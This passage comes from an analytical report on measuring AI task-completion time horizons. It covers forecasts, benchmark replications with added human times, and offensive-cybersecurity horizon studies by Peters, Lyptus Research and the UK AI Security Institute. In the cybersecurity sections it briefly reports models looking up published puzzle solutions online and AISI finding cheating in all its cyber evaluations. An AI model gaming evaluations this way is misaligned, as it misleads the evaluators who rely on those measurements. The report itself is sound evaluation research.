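Here *b* and *r* are sigmoids that depend on the release date, *r* applies only to reasoning models, and γ₁ and γ₂ set the scale. Because the two parts multiply, reasoning can keep the horizon growing quickly while base ability levels off. Ge and colleagues estimate that base ability passed its inflection point on November 21, 2024, and that reasoning would pass its own on June 6, 2026. Their forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 3, 2026, and then flattens unless there is another breakthrough.

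They also prove that if technologies improve in staggered waves, with overall ability the product of evenly spaced sigmoids, ability grows exponentially until the first inflection point, more and more slowly until the last, and then levels off. This can explain a long period of growth but not an acceleration, because each sigmoid's percentage growth rate only falls. In the fitted model, the acceleration comes from the "1 +" in the formula, which lets reasoning start with almost no effect and then add to the growth of base ability.

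Ge and colleagues compared the models by their average squared error. Taking square roots gives typical errors of 14 minutes for the model with two sigmoids, 18 for METR's exponential and 54 for a version with exponentials in place of the sigmoids. The comparison is unreliable, because that last version could reproduce METR's curve almost exactly with γ₂ close to zero, so its shape can't explain an error three times as large. The error is that large because they fitted the model to the outcomes of individual runs and then scored it on something else. They acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, that all the errors are in-sample, and that their own model has more parameters than METR's. They also consider continued exponential growth plausible.

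### How the forecasts turned out

The February paper fitted its simple sigmoid without Claude Opus 4.5, which METR had added to its page in December 2025 with a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. That estimate was already slightly above the curve's highest possible ceiling, although the lower end of METR's confidence interval was well below it.

Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 with a horizon of about 12 hours. This estimate used TH1.1, on which GPT-5's horizon was 55% longer than on TH1. Raising the ceiling by the same proportion brings it to about seven hours, within Opus 4.6's interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The results on individual tasks are harder to reconcile with a seven-hour ceiling. Cotra reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview and the 16-hour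 warning.

The simple sigmoid's forecast was wrong. According to Faisal, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached a horizon of about a working week (roughly 40 hours) by the November 2026 update from Kinniment and colleagues. Most of the human times in TH2 are estimates, but they would have to be almost six times too long for the true horizon to be below seven hours. Growth in absolute terms also didn't peak in mid-2025. On TH1.1, the best horizon rose by about an hour and a half per month between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6. From then until November 2026, it rose by about three hours per month.

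The model with separate base and reasoning abilities has had a shorter test. Its predictions for the period before July 2026 were nearly the same as METR's trend, so the horizons measured for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview can't be used to choose between them. Starting from GPT-5's horizon, growth at METR's long-run TH1 rate would have reached about seven hours by July. Both parts of the model were then at or past their halfway points, which leaves room for roughly one more doubling, to about 15 hours, or 23 on the TH1.1 scale. The 40 hours reported in November is 1.7 times that 23-hour figure, but errors in the estimated human times could be that large. The result is evidence against a plateau in the second half of 2026 but doesn't rule one out.

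The forum post *METR Time Horizons* also forecast a slowdown, based on the cost of training. It calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicted slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind reasoning models, made up a sizable share of spending on computing power. METR's November update gave a doubling time of 3.6 months, which is equivalent to tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not yet appeared in METR's trend. However, a trend fitted over several years would show a very recent slowdown only faintly.

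Extrapolating exponential growth gave a fairly accurate forecast for the year. A doubling time of 4.3 months, starting from about five hours for Opus 4.5 in November 2025, gives 35 hours a year later, close to the working week that METR reported. Some forecasts made during the year were further off. In January, Cotra expected a 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. By March, after Opus 4.6, she expected more than 100 hours.

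One year of new results can't show whether growth is exponential or faster. Moss's quadratic curve would put the horizon somewhat above 35 hours in November 2026, but the difference from exponential growth is small compared with the uncertainty in METR's estimates. By November 2027, exponential growth from 40 hours would bring the horizon to roughly 280 hours, while the quadratic curve would bring it to about 730. To distinguish the two curves, METR would need tasks that take people several hundred hours, with human completion times accurate to within a factor of two.

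## Public benchmarks with human times added

Every refit described so far depends on METR's own tasks. Public benchmarks are an easy source of other tasks because many already have published scores for dozens of AI models, but they usually lack human times. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents for long tasks, found only a small set of benchmarks that report such times directly. Several analysts have therefore added the times themselves.

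These replications add human completion times to public benchmarks, either for each task or for each class of tasks, such as "easy" and "hard", and then fit the success curves and the trend line as METR does.

The quality of the result depends on where the human times come from. Some benchmarks sort tasks into broad time bands, which hide the differences within each band. An open-ended band also has no natural midpoint. For "under 15 minutes", the geometric mean of the endpoints is 3.9 minutes if the shortest tasks take one minute, but 8.7 minutes if they take five. Estimated times may be off by a factor that varies with task length, which changes the doubling time under the *k* and *c* rule. Competition records are real times, but they come from the fastest entrants and may include time when nobody was working.

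### METR's check on SWE-bench Verified

Kwa and colleagues at METR ran an early check of this kind in the paper that introduced the time horizon, so it is not independent evidence. They used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs and other issues from open-source projects such as matplotlib and django. Annotators had sorted the issues into four bands by how long an engineer would need to fix them: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, and more than four hours. Kwa and colleagues assigned each issue the geometric mean of its band (3.9, 30, 120 or 480 minutes) and used the published results of six models.

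From late 2023 through 2024, the horizon on these issues doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks.

METR attributes the difference to the times it assigned to the easiest issues. Its contractors fixed four issues from the shortest band in 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The geometric mean is 33 minutes, more than eight times the 3.9 minutes METR had assigned. Two issues from the one-to-four-hour band took 132 minutes on average, close to the assigned 120. Underestimating the times only for easy issues makes weak models look weaker than they are. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 50 seconds on SWE-bench Verified and more than six minutes on METR's tasks, while OpenAI's o1 had horizons of 51 and 39 minutes, respectively.

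This explanation could account for the whole gap. The two bands are two doublings apart by the contractors' times but almost five by the assigned times. That makes *c* about 2.5, enough to turn a true doubling time of 173 days into a measured one of 70. However, the correction rests on only six issues, and the measured doubling time also depends on how METR treated the bands. If METR had assumed that the shortest issues take five minutes instead of one, the same rule would give a doubling time of about 90 days.

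Some of the eightfold gap may reflect a real difference in familiarity with the code rather than an error. The annotators assumed an engineer who had already spent a few hours with the code, whereas METR's contractors were new to it. Learning an unfamiliar project adds proportionally more time to a ten-minute fix than to a three-hour one. The faster doubling time could therefore be more accurate for comparing AI with engineers who know the code.

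### METR's comparison across domains

In July 2025, METR extended the approach to nine public benchmarks and to Tesla's driver-assistance software. Many benchmarks publish only an overall percentage for each model, which is not enough to estimate both a horizon and a slope. For these, METR assumed a slope of 0.6, the average on its own suite, and searched for the horizon at which the predicted average score equaled the actual one. Where scores were available for separate tasks or difficulty classes, METR estimated both the horizon and the slope.

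It also allowed for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. If *g* is the chance of guessing correctly and *L*(*t*) is the usual logistic curve, then

*p* = *g* + (1 − *g*)·*L*(*t*)

With four answers to choose from, a model at its 50% horizon should therefore answer 62.5% of questions correctly.

The assumed slope is harmless when a model scores near 50% but not when it scores much higher. For example, a hypothetical benchmark might have equal numbers of 5-, 20- and 80-minute tasks.

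| Overall score | Horizon if the slope is 0.6 | Horizon if the slope is 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 36 minutes | 31 minutes |
| 90% | 6.4 hours | 2.4 hours |

If the best score rises from 60% to 90% in a year, the doubling time is 3.5 months with the shallower slope and 5.4 months with the steeper one. METR found this distortion on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems on which success falls steeply with length. The shortcut overstated the horizon of OpenAI's o4-mini and how fast horizons were growing.

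The human times varied even more in quality. For GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, METR averaged the times of two experts. For OSWorld, which tests whether AI can operate a computer from screenshots, it divided the lengths of recorded demonstrations by 0.72, because people succeeded on 72% of the tasks. Thomas Kwa supplied times for the MATH benchmark by solving problems himself, getting 24 of 28 right, and based the LiveCodeBench times on his own practice for job interviews: 8 minutes for an easy problem, 20 for a medium one and 40 for a hard one. For AIME, a mathematics contest, he divided the three-hour exam among the questions, assuming that the longest takes five times as long as the shortest. *BRIDGE* criticizes this reliance on heuristics that differ between benchmarks.

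In software, mathematics and science questions, the best horizons ranged from 50 to 200 minutes or more and doubled every two to six months. METR's own suite was in the middle, with a horizon of about 100 minutes and a doubling time of about four months. Among the examples METR singled out, horizons grew fastest on AIME-style problems, doubling about every three months.

Horizons for computer use, on OSWorld and the web-browsing benchmark WebArena, were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. METR put them about two years behind, which is consistent with that range because six doublings of four months each make a factor of 64. Poor tools may explain part of the lag. OSWorld's developers found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of the failures they examined.

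Tesla's software improved much more slowly, with a doubling time of about 20 months. METR counted an hour of driving without an intervention by the driver as success on a one-hour task. It multiplied the average time between interventions by ln 2 to get the 50% horizon, which assumes a constant rate of interventions. The data came from drivers' reports, and drivers may switch the system on only where they expect it to work well. METR thinks Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla, so these figures describe Tesla rather than self-driving in general.

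The method failed for questions about videos, where METR used the length of the video as the human time. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating this trend would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes. METR considers a horizon meaningless when most models have slopes below 0.25, and it left this benchmark out of the main analysis.

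METR also ran GPT-4o-mini on CG-Bench, whose 3,000 questions come with the length of the relevant footage. Success fell by less than one percentage point per doubling of that length, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect, so irrelevant footage didn't seem to explain the weak link between video length and success. But neither the full length of a video nor the length of its relevant footage is really a human time, because a person can skip ahead. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, METR found that the price of a job didn't predict o1's success either.

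No domain showed growth clearly slower than exponential. But METR warns that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to train on, and that developers may build benchmarks in areas where progress is about to happen. The study makes it unlikely that exponential growth is specific to METR's tasks, but it gives much weaker support to any particular doubling time.

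### WeirdML: times estimated by AI

The first outside replication uses *WeirdML*, a benchmark that tests AI models on unusual machine learning problems. In one problem, the model has to train a program to recognize a circle, square, triangle, pentagon or star among scattered points. METR pays for the benchmark's use of commercial AI models, but the benchmark's author calculated the time horizons and posted them on LessWrong as *WeirdML Time Horizons*.

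Timing people was too expensive, so four AI models estimated how long a median AI researcher would need without AI help. For each of the benchmark's 17 tasks, they estimated the time to reach each of five scores, from 25% to 95%. The models received the task description and examples of AI-written code with their scores. Their estimates sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten. The logistic fit uses all four estimates for each task and score.

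The resulting horizons doubled every 4.8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.8 to 5.8 months. They rose from 24 minutes for GPT-4 in June 2023 to 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The Opus 4.6 horizon is about three times METR's estimate, and GPT-5's horizon of 14.5 hours is about four times METR's estimate on TH1.1.

The author thinks the AI estimates are too long. The author's own estimates for three tasks, made before looking at the AI's, were a third as long at the 25% score and an eighth as long at the 95% score. The gap widens with difficulty, so if the author's guesses are right, *c* is above 1 and the measured doubling time is too short. Calibrating the AI estimates to those guesses raised the doubling time to 5.7 months (4.4 to 6.8). It also brought the horizons close to METR's, which the author says is probably a coincidence.

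The author also fitted GPT-5's results separately for low, medium and high scores. The three horizons should agree if tasks that take people equally long are equally hard for AI, but the horizon was shorter for high scores than for low ones. Calibration made the disagreement worse. This suggests that the estimated times may be wrong, or that success depends on more than human time. The author suggests that a high score on one task may depend on one brilliant insight, while a low score on another may take a person just as long because it requires a lot of routine code, which AI writes easily.

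The author compares the result with METR's seven-month doubling time, but METR's trend since 2023 covers a period closer to WeirdML's. That trend has a doubling time of 5.4 months on TH1 and 4.3 months on TH1.1, both within WeirdML's confidence interval. The interval comes from resampling the 17 tasks, so it doesn't account for any bias the four AI estimators share.

WeirdML offers less support for METR's faster rate since 2024. In the author's table of horizons, the best horizon grew about twentyfold from Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 to Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, doubling every 4.6 months. METR measured doubling times of 3.6 months on TH1 and 2.9 months on TH1.1 for models since 2024. But the interval for Claude 3 Opus runs from 16 minutes to 2.3 hours, and if the true value were at the bottom of that range, the WeirdML doubling time would be about three months.

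### Project Euler: times from a leaderboard

Holmes and Schmitt had actual human times for their 50 programming puzzles because Project Euler records how long after a puzzle's publication each user submits the right answer. Many users start hours or days late, so Holmes and Schmitt took the geometric mean of only the five fastest times. The 3,840 AI attempts came from MathArena, a project that tests models on new mathematics problems.

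| AI model | 50% horizon | 90% confidence interval | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4.3 hours | 2.7–10.1 hours | 1.35 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.4 hours | 1.8–9.3 hours | 1.27 hours |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 2.6 hours | 1.8–5.0 hours | 1.30 hours |

Only three or four of the puzzles take humans longer than these 50% horizons. The best horizon rose 47-fold from Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 to GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and a line through the seven record-setting models gives a doubling time of about 75 days. The starting point is uncertain, since Gemini 2.5 Pro solved only 15% of its attempts and its horizon of about five minutes has an interval of two to nine minutes. Holmes and Schmitt present the 75-day figure as a description of their data, not as a stable law.

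The horizon estimate depends heavily on which solvers' times are used. With only the fastest solver, GPT-5.4's horizon would be 2.7 hours, and with the fastest 50 it would be 107 hours. Between those two choices, the average puzzle time rises about 12-fold, while the horizon rises 40-fold. Slower solvers and late starters therefore seem to raise the times for hard puzzles more than for easy ones, which would also shorten the doubling time. Holmes and Schmitt did not recalculate the trend with other groups of solvers.

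Two differences between the human and AI conditions also complicate the comparison. People could keep submitting answers until the site accepted one, whereas a model without additional software could submit only one. Some of the fastest people may also have had AI help, especially on the later puzzles. If so, the recorded times for those puzzles are too short, and the horizons of the newest models, which attempted more of them, are probably too short as well.

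The software around a model made a large difference to its time horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of 34 minutes, but 86 minutes with a more elaborate solving procedure, a gain equal to more than three months of progress at the measured rate. The trend line excludes such versions, but on benchmark leaderboards that mix different setups, differences in score may reflect the software as well as the model.

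Exponential and logistic curves gave similar 50% horizons, at 4.1 and 4.3 hours for GPT-5.4 and 3.0 and 3.4 hours for Opus 4.6. The exponential curve's median fit was high, but individual fits ranged from 47% of the variation explained for GPT-5.1 to 99% for GPT-5.4. Holmes and Schmitt had to drop any group of puzzles that a model never solved, because zero has no logarithm. This removed the results most likely to show success falling faster than the exponential predicts.

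The 80% horizons suggest that a constant hazard often doesn't fit these puzzles. Under a constant hazard, a model's 80% horizon would be 0.32 times its 50% horizon. In the logistic fits, GPT-5.4's ratio is almost exactly that, but the other 16 models without additional software all have higher ratios, up to about 0.6. The ratio was usually about 0.2 on METR's tasks, so success falls more sharply with human time on these puzzles. Holmes and Schmitt note that solving a Project Euler problem often depends on finding one mathematical idea, which doesn't fit a constant hazard.

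The share of attempts at these puzzles that models solved rose from 15% to 89% in a year. The steep curves can't explain the short doubling time, since they slow the horizon's growth. The doubling time of 75 days is a little shorter than METR's 89 days on TH1.1 for models since 2024, and METR had also found fast growth in contest mathematics.

### Other benchmarks of 2026

*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould and Woodruff, has the widest collection of added times, covering 43 benchmarks. It tests how well 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, answer without writing out their reasoning. Ward and colleagues had recorded human times for some benchmarks, ran small trials for others, and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to estimate the rest, giving it examples of real human times. The horizon doubled every 373 days, much more slowly than METR's, but it measures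 a different ability because the models could not reason in writing. The doubling time stayed roughly the same when Ward and colleagues dropped the questions with AI-estimated times and kept only those with measured human times.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) includes the human times needed for a replication but reports no horizon in its main results. Its 108 computer tasks take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes in the original OSWorld. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of them. If every task took the median time and the slope were 0.6, that score would imply a horizon of about 20 minutes. This estimate is crude, and it may mislead because *OSWorld 2.0* reports that tasks people find easy are often still hard for AI.

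*The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) tests whether AI can gather information from the web and organize it in documents. Its developers used Google Drive's edit history, which records activity about every three minutes, to estimate how long people had worked on the reference answers. The average was roughly three hours per task. The developers did not run a controlled human baseline. Timing one person on each of the 110 tasks would have cost about $4,950 in wages at $15 an hour, and a single attempt per task would have left the individual times very uncertain.

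The table compares the horizons from benchmarks with added human times. Ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Benchmark | Source of human times | Best 50% horizon | Doubling time | Model releases covered | Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Annotators' time bands | 51 minutes | About 70 days (2.3 months) | Late 2023 to late 2024 | Kwa and colleagues |
| Software, mathematics and science benchmarks | Timings, expert annotations and estimates | 50 to over 200 minutes | 2–6 months | Up to 2025 | METR |
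| OSWorld and WebArena | Recorded demonstrations | 40–100 times shorter than in the row above | Similar to the row above | Up to 2025 | METR |
| Tesla's driver-assistance software | Distance and assumed speed | – | About 20 months | Up to 2025 | METR |
| Video-MME (questions about videos) | Length of the video | Not meaningful | – | Up to Gemini 1.5 | METR |
| WeirdML | Estimates by four AI models | 38 hours | 4.8 months (3.8–5.8) | June 2023 to February 2026 | *WeirdML Time Horizons* |
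| WeirdML, calibrated | The same, adjusted to the author's guesses for three tasks | 3–8 times shorter | 5.7 months (4.4–6.8) | June 2023 to February 2026 | *WeirdML Time Horizons* |
| Project Euler | Five fastest solvers | 4.3 hours | About 75 days (2.5 months) | March 2025 to March 2026 | Holmes and Schmitt |
| 43 benchmarks, without written reasoning | Recorded times, small trials and AI estimates | About 3 minutes | 373 days (167–691) | 2019 to 2026 | Ward and colleagues |

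## Replications on cybersecurity tasks

Cybersecurity suits a replication of METR's method because its public benchmarks include tasks that take people from a second to a full day. Most of the longer tasks come from capture-the-flag contests, in which teams solve security puzzles and prove each solution by submitting a hidden string, the flag. Some contests record when the first team solved each puzzle, so researchers don't have to guess how long those puzzles take people.

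Sean Peters, a software engineer, published the first cyber time horizons in July 2025. He and Jack Payne then began a larger study, which the non-profit Lyptus Research released in spring 2026. The only other independent group with results is the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has measured horizons on its own tasks.

### Five benchmarks and a six-minute horizon

*AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) covers 552 tasks from five benchmarks. Peters did the study to learn the method and paid for it himself. He wrote 200 of the tasks, all terminal commands that an expert can type within 30 seconds. Another 162 ask for somewhat longer commands. The other 190 are contest puzzles: 100 for beginners, 50 from a university contest and 40 from international contests. The hardest of the international puzzles took the first team to solve it 25 hours.

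Only those last 40 puzzles have recorded human times. Peters timed some of the shortest tasks by hand and estimated the rest. For the other three benchmarks, Peters relied on AI assistance, especially for long and complex tasks, where a software engineer's judgment was least reliable.

Each model attempted each task once. On the contest puzzles, it could make at most 15 or 25 tool calls (actions such as running a command). The 50% horizon of the best models doubled about every five months between GPT-2 in 2019 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025, with an R² of 0.94. It had reached six minutes by mid-2025.

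The high R² is weak evidence that the five-month doubling time is right. The trend line is based on only seven models, none released between March 2022 and June 2024, because companies had withdrawn GPT-4 and other models Peters wanted to test. The early end of the line is also doubtful. Going back from six minutes at one doubling every five months gives GPT-2 a horizon of about a thirtieth of a second, but the shortest task takes half a second. GPT-2's horizon must therefore have been extrapolated, unless it was far above the line. Peters also gave GPT-2 and GPT-3 zero on every contest puzzle without running them. That assumption is reasonable, but it doesn't help determine where between zero and a few seconds their horizons lay.

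The results for recent models are noisy too. OpenAI's small o4-mini did slightly better than the larger o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Peters found no scoring error and thought chance was the most likely explanation, since each model had only one attempt per task and few tasks took longer than ten minutes.

### Why the horizon was a tenth of METR's

Peters compared the six minutes with the roughly 60 minutes that METR's original paper reported for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR later measured 110 minutes for o3, one of the models Peters tested, so the gap for the same model is closer to twentyfold.

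The human times could explain much of why the horizons were low. A first-solve time is the fastest team's time in an international contest, whereas METR timed hired professionals who were not necessarily the best in the world at the task. Peters also used the contest times as reference points when estimating times for other puzzles, so the bias could extend to the beginners' tasks. When a commenter on LessWrong raised this, Peters agreed that it could be a significant reason for the low horizons. The choice of solvers had an effect this large for the Project Euler puzzles.

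However, first-solve times can underestimate or overestimate the work a puzzle takes. Several team members may work on a puzzle at once, so the total hours of work exceed the recorded time. A team may also spend the first few hours on other puzzles, which makes the recorded time too long. The second error probably matters most for hard puzzles, which teams tend to leave until later.

The limit on tool calls also lowered the horizon. A puzzle that takes a person several hours may need more than 25 actions, and a model that reaches the limit fails even if it was making progress. METR checks that its models have enough budget. Some of the public tasks were also impossible to solve as supplied. Peters fixed or worked around many such faults, but any that remained would lower every model's score.

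Another error would have raised the horizons. The models had almost certainly seen many of the public puzzles during training, and Peters found some of them searching the web for published solutions and then restricted their network access. Correcting for this error would widen the gap.

Peters also suggested that security work may really be harder for AI. It often involves a long search with little feedback, and one wrong step can ruin an attempt, while a programmer can usually run the code, read the error and try again. The 2025 data can't separate this effect from the measurement problems. But *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) noted that by November, Anthropic had reported that Claude Opus 4.5 solved about 82% of a subset of the international contest puzzles on the first attempt. Under the five-month trend, the best models would have had a horizon of only about 12 minutes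 by then. Models had improved quickly, but Anthropic had also used its own testing setup, and the result suggests that Peters's setup had held models back.

### Better human times and a slower long-run trend

The follow-up study addressed several of these faults. Peters and Payne planned several runs per task, time estimates from a security professional, and two more benchmarks based on vulnerabilities in real software, since all of the long tasks in the first study were contest puzzles. The finished study has 291 tasks. Ten offensive-security professionals calibrated its time estimates, according to *Import AI 452* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter that quotes the Lyptus report. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Cybersecurity Tasks* (Miller, 2026), the abstract of a conference talk by one of Peters and Payne's collaborators, describes a companion study in which people attempted tasks of increasing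 length. Lyptus Research has published the dataset.

The 50% horizon doubled every 9.8 months for models released since 2019 and every 5.7 months for those released since 2024. GPT-5.3 Codex reached 3.1 hours and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 3.2 hours, both above the two trend lines.

Peters's doubling time of five months is measured from 2019, so the comparable figure from the better-designed study is 9.8 months, not 5.7. That study therefore found growth about half as fast over nearly the same years.

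The Lyptus and Peters estimates differ most for the oldest models. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* puts GPT-2, the starting point of the Lyptus trend, at 30 seconds, about 900 times the value implied by Peters's trend line. For the best models of spring 2025, going back from 3.2 hours at 5.7 months per doubling gives a little under an hour, roughly ten times Peters's six minutes.

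Changes in the human times help explain this. The table compares Peters's ranges with those in *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the Lyptus report.

| Benchmark | Human times in Peters's study | Human times in the Lyptus study |
|---|---|---|
| CyBashBench (short commands) | 1–30 seconds | 5 seconds–5.6 minutes |
| NL2Bash (longer commands) | 4 seconds–4 minutes | 9.5 seconds–18 minutes |
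| InterCode-CTF (beginners' puzzles) | 10 seconds–10 minutes | 4.5–41 minutes |
| NYU CTF (university contest) | 2 minutes–6 hours | 35 minutes–6.8 hours |
| CyBench (international contests) | 2 minutes–25 hours | 37 minutes–6.3 hours |
| CVE-Bench (real software) | – | 2.4–4.6 hours |
| CyberGym (real software) | – | 2.8–6.5 hours |

The Lyptus study's time estimates are longer than Peters's for the short tasks and shorter for the longest ones. Peters's times span about 16.5 doublings from the shortest task to the longest, and the Lyptus times about 12.3. If the Lyptus times are right, *c* in the earlier error rule was about 1.3 in Peters's study, so a true doubling time of 9.8 months would be measured as about 7.3. That would explain roughly half the gap between 9.8 months and five. The calculation is rough because the Lyptus study dropped many of Peters's tasks, so the two ranges may not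 cover the same tasks. The extrapolated horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-3 could account for the rest of the gap.

The same changes raised the horizons. A model that could just solve tasks in the middle of the beginners' set in 2025 had a horizon of a minute or two under the old human times and well over ten minutes under the new ones. This supports the idea that the tenfold gap came more from the human times than from any special difficulty of security work. However, the models in the new study also had a larger budget, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the human times.

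The comparison with METR depends just as much on GPT-2's horizon, which is two seconds in METR's data and 30 seconds in Lyptus's. If the Lyptus horizons had grown to 3.2 hours from two seconds instead of 30, they would have doubled about every six months on average, slightly faster than in METR's long-run trend. The 9.8-month doubling time therefore doesn't show that AI has improved more slowly at security than at programming since 2019. It depends on whether GPT-2 could do half of all 2-second tasks or half of all 30-second tasks, which matters little for judging today's models.

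### The AI Security Institute's estimates

*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published by AISI in May 2026, describes results on AISI's own suite of self-contained cyber tasks, the longest of which takes an expert 12 hours. AISI timed experts completing over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the others, so it measured a larger share of its task times than Peters did. It reports 80% horizons and allows 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes under these conditions.

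In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months for both 50% and 80% horizons. In February 2026, it estimated 4.7 months. AISI calls this an acceleration, but part of the change may come from the choice of years. The February trend starts with the first reasoning models in late 2024, while AISI gives no starting date for the November trend. In the Lyptus data, changing only the start year from 2019 to 2024 shortened the doubling time from 9.8 to 5.7 months.

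AISI tested whether any one model drove the February result by leaving out each model in turn. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which is reassuring for a trend based on few models. However, this range is not a confidence interval, because every version uses the same tasks and human times. Only six of those tasks take eight hours or more.

Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then far exceeded the trend. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI removed the token cap. As with METR's TH1.1, the models fail the longest tasks too rarely, so the upper ends of their confidence intervals are very high. AISI couldn't tell whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

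AISI has since published some newer horizons, though its list of posts up to late October 2026 includes no new headline doubling time. In summer 2026, it estimated the best models' 80% horizon at roughly two hours with the same token cap. If Sonnet 4.5 was typical of the best models when it came out in September 2025, doubling every 4.7 months would have brought the horizon to about one hour by the end of June 2026.

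Cheating by models may cause errors in these estimates. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Undetected cheating lengthens a model's measured horizon, and if newer models cheat more often or more skillfully, it also shortens the measured doubling time.

### What a larger token budget does to the horizon

The Lyptus group and AISI both found that their token caps had a large effect on measured time horizons. GPT-5.3 Codex's 50% horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when its cap went from two million to ten million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that one recent model's 80% horizon rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about four hours with 50 million. For the best models, the same increase raised the 80% horizon from roughly two hours to 14.

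To compare these results, let *B* be the token budget, *B*₀ the original budget, and *s* the number of times the horizon doubles for each doubling of the budget:

log₂ *h*(*B*) = log₂ *h*(*B*₀) + *s*·log₂(*B*/*B*₀)

For GPT-5.3 Codex, a fivefold budget made the horizon 3.4 times as long, so *s* is about 0.76. AISI's twentyfold budget increase gives an *s* of 0.60 for the model whose horizon started at 40 minutes and 0.65 for the best models. The two groups found nearly the same effect, although they used different tasks and success rates.

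The two longest horizons, the Lyptus group's 10.5 hours and AISI's 14 hours, are less certain than the others. According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, the Lyptus group reran only the tasks that GPT-5.3 Codex had failed. Some of those attempts might have succeeded the second time even with the original token budget, and no earlier success could become a failure, so the 10.5 hours reflects both the extra tokens and the second chance. It is also longer than any human time in the summary's list, and AISI's 14 hours is longer than its 12-hour maximum. In May, AISI had said that it couldn't calculate horizons without the cap because the success rates were so high. Its later estimates come from a penalized logistic fit, which can produce an estimate even when a model rarely fails, but that estimate then depends partly on the penalty, as it did in METR's old fitting code.

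The direction of the effect is better established. Around 8% of AISI's cyber tasks were solved only with budgets of ten million tokens or more. AISI also looked for the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each of 78 cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. The number of tokens needed scaled with the time humans take, raised to a power of about 0.7 to 1.0. A fixed token cap therefore cuts off long tasks first, which steepens the success curve and shortens the horizon.

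With a twentyfold token budget, the horizons of the best models grew only sevenfold. If tokens were the only limit, the horizons would have grown at least twentyfold, so many of the remaining failures must have other causes.

AISI found that newer models benefit more from extra tokens, so a token cap lowers the growth rate of measured time horizons as well as their level. It would affect only the level if every model had the same *s*. For models released over the year before the study, the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. The same change would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to 2.9 months, raising growth from 2.6 to 4.1 doublings a year. Since a twentyfold budget is 4.3 doublings, *s* would have to increase by about 0.35 each year. That can't continue for long, because *s* is already around 0.65 and time horizons would soon have to grow more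 than proportionally with tokens.

AISI uses the cap to make models comparable, but any single cap affects old and new models differently. An old model may stop improving after a few hundred thousand tokens, while a new one may still be making progress when it reaches the cap. METR makes the same distinction in a July 2026 note on measures of model ability. It says a plain score is adequate when more spending hardly changes it, but the measure has to account for spending when the returns are high.

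### How the rates and levels compare

The last column of the table gives METR's doubling time for the most similar period.

| Study | Limit per attempt | Best horizon | Doubling time | Model releases covered | METR's doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters | 15 or 25 tool calls on contest puzzles | 6 minutes (50%) | About 5 months | 2019 to June 2025 | 6.8 months |
| Lyptus | 2 million tokens | 3.2 hours (50%) | 9.8 months | 2019 to early 2026 | 6.5 months |
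| Lyptus | 2 million tokens | 3.2 hours (50%) | 5.7 months | 2024 to early 2026 | 2.9–3.6 months |
| AISI | 2.5 million tokens | About 2 hours (80%), mid-2026 | 4.7 months | Late 2024 to February 2026 | 4.2 months |

For recent models, the Lyptus group and AISI agree fairly well. Their doubling times differ by one month, and AISI's trend starts later, which would shorten its doubling time if progress sped up when reasoning models arrived. Both doubling times are well below METR's original seven months. The long-run rate is much less certain, since Peters estimated a doubling time of 5 months and the Lyptus group 9.8 months from overlapping sets of tasks.

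The two groups also agree on how far models with downloadable weights trail the best closed ones, a comparison that depends less on how long the tasks take humans. The Lyptus group estimated that China's GLM-5 was 5.7 months behind. In July 2026, AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro about as well as one released five months earlier. These are different models, but the similar lags suggest that the two task suites measure much the same ability.

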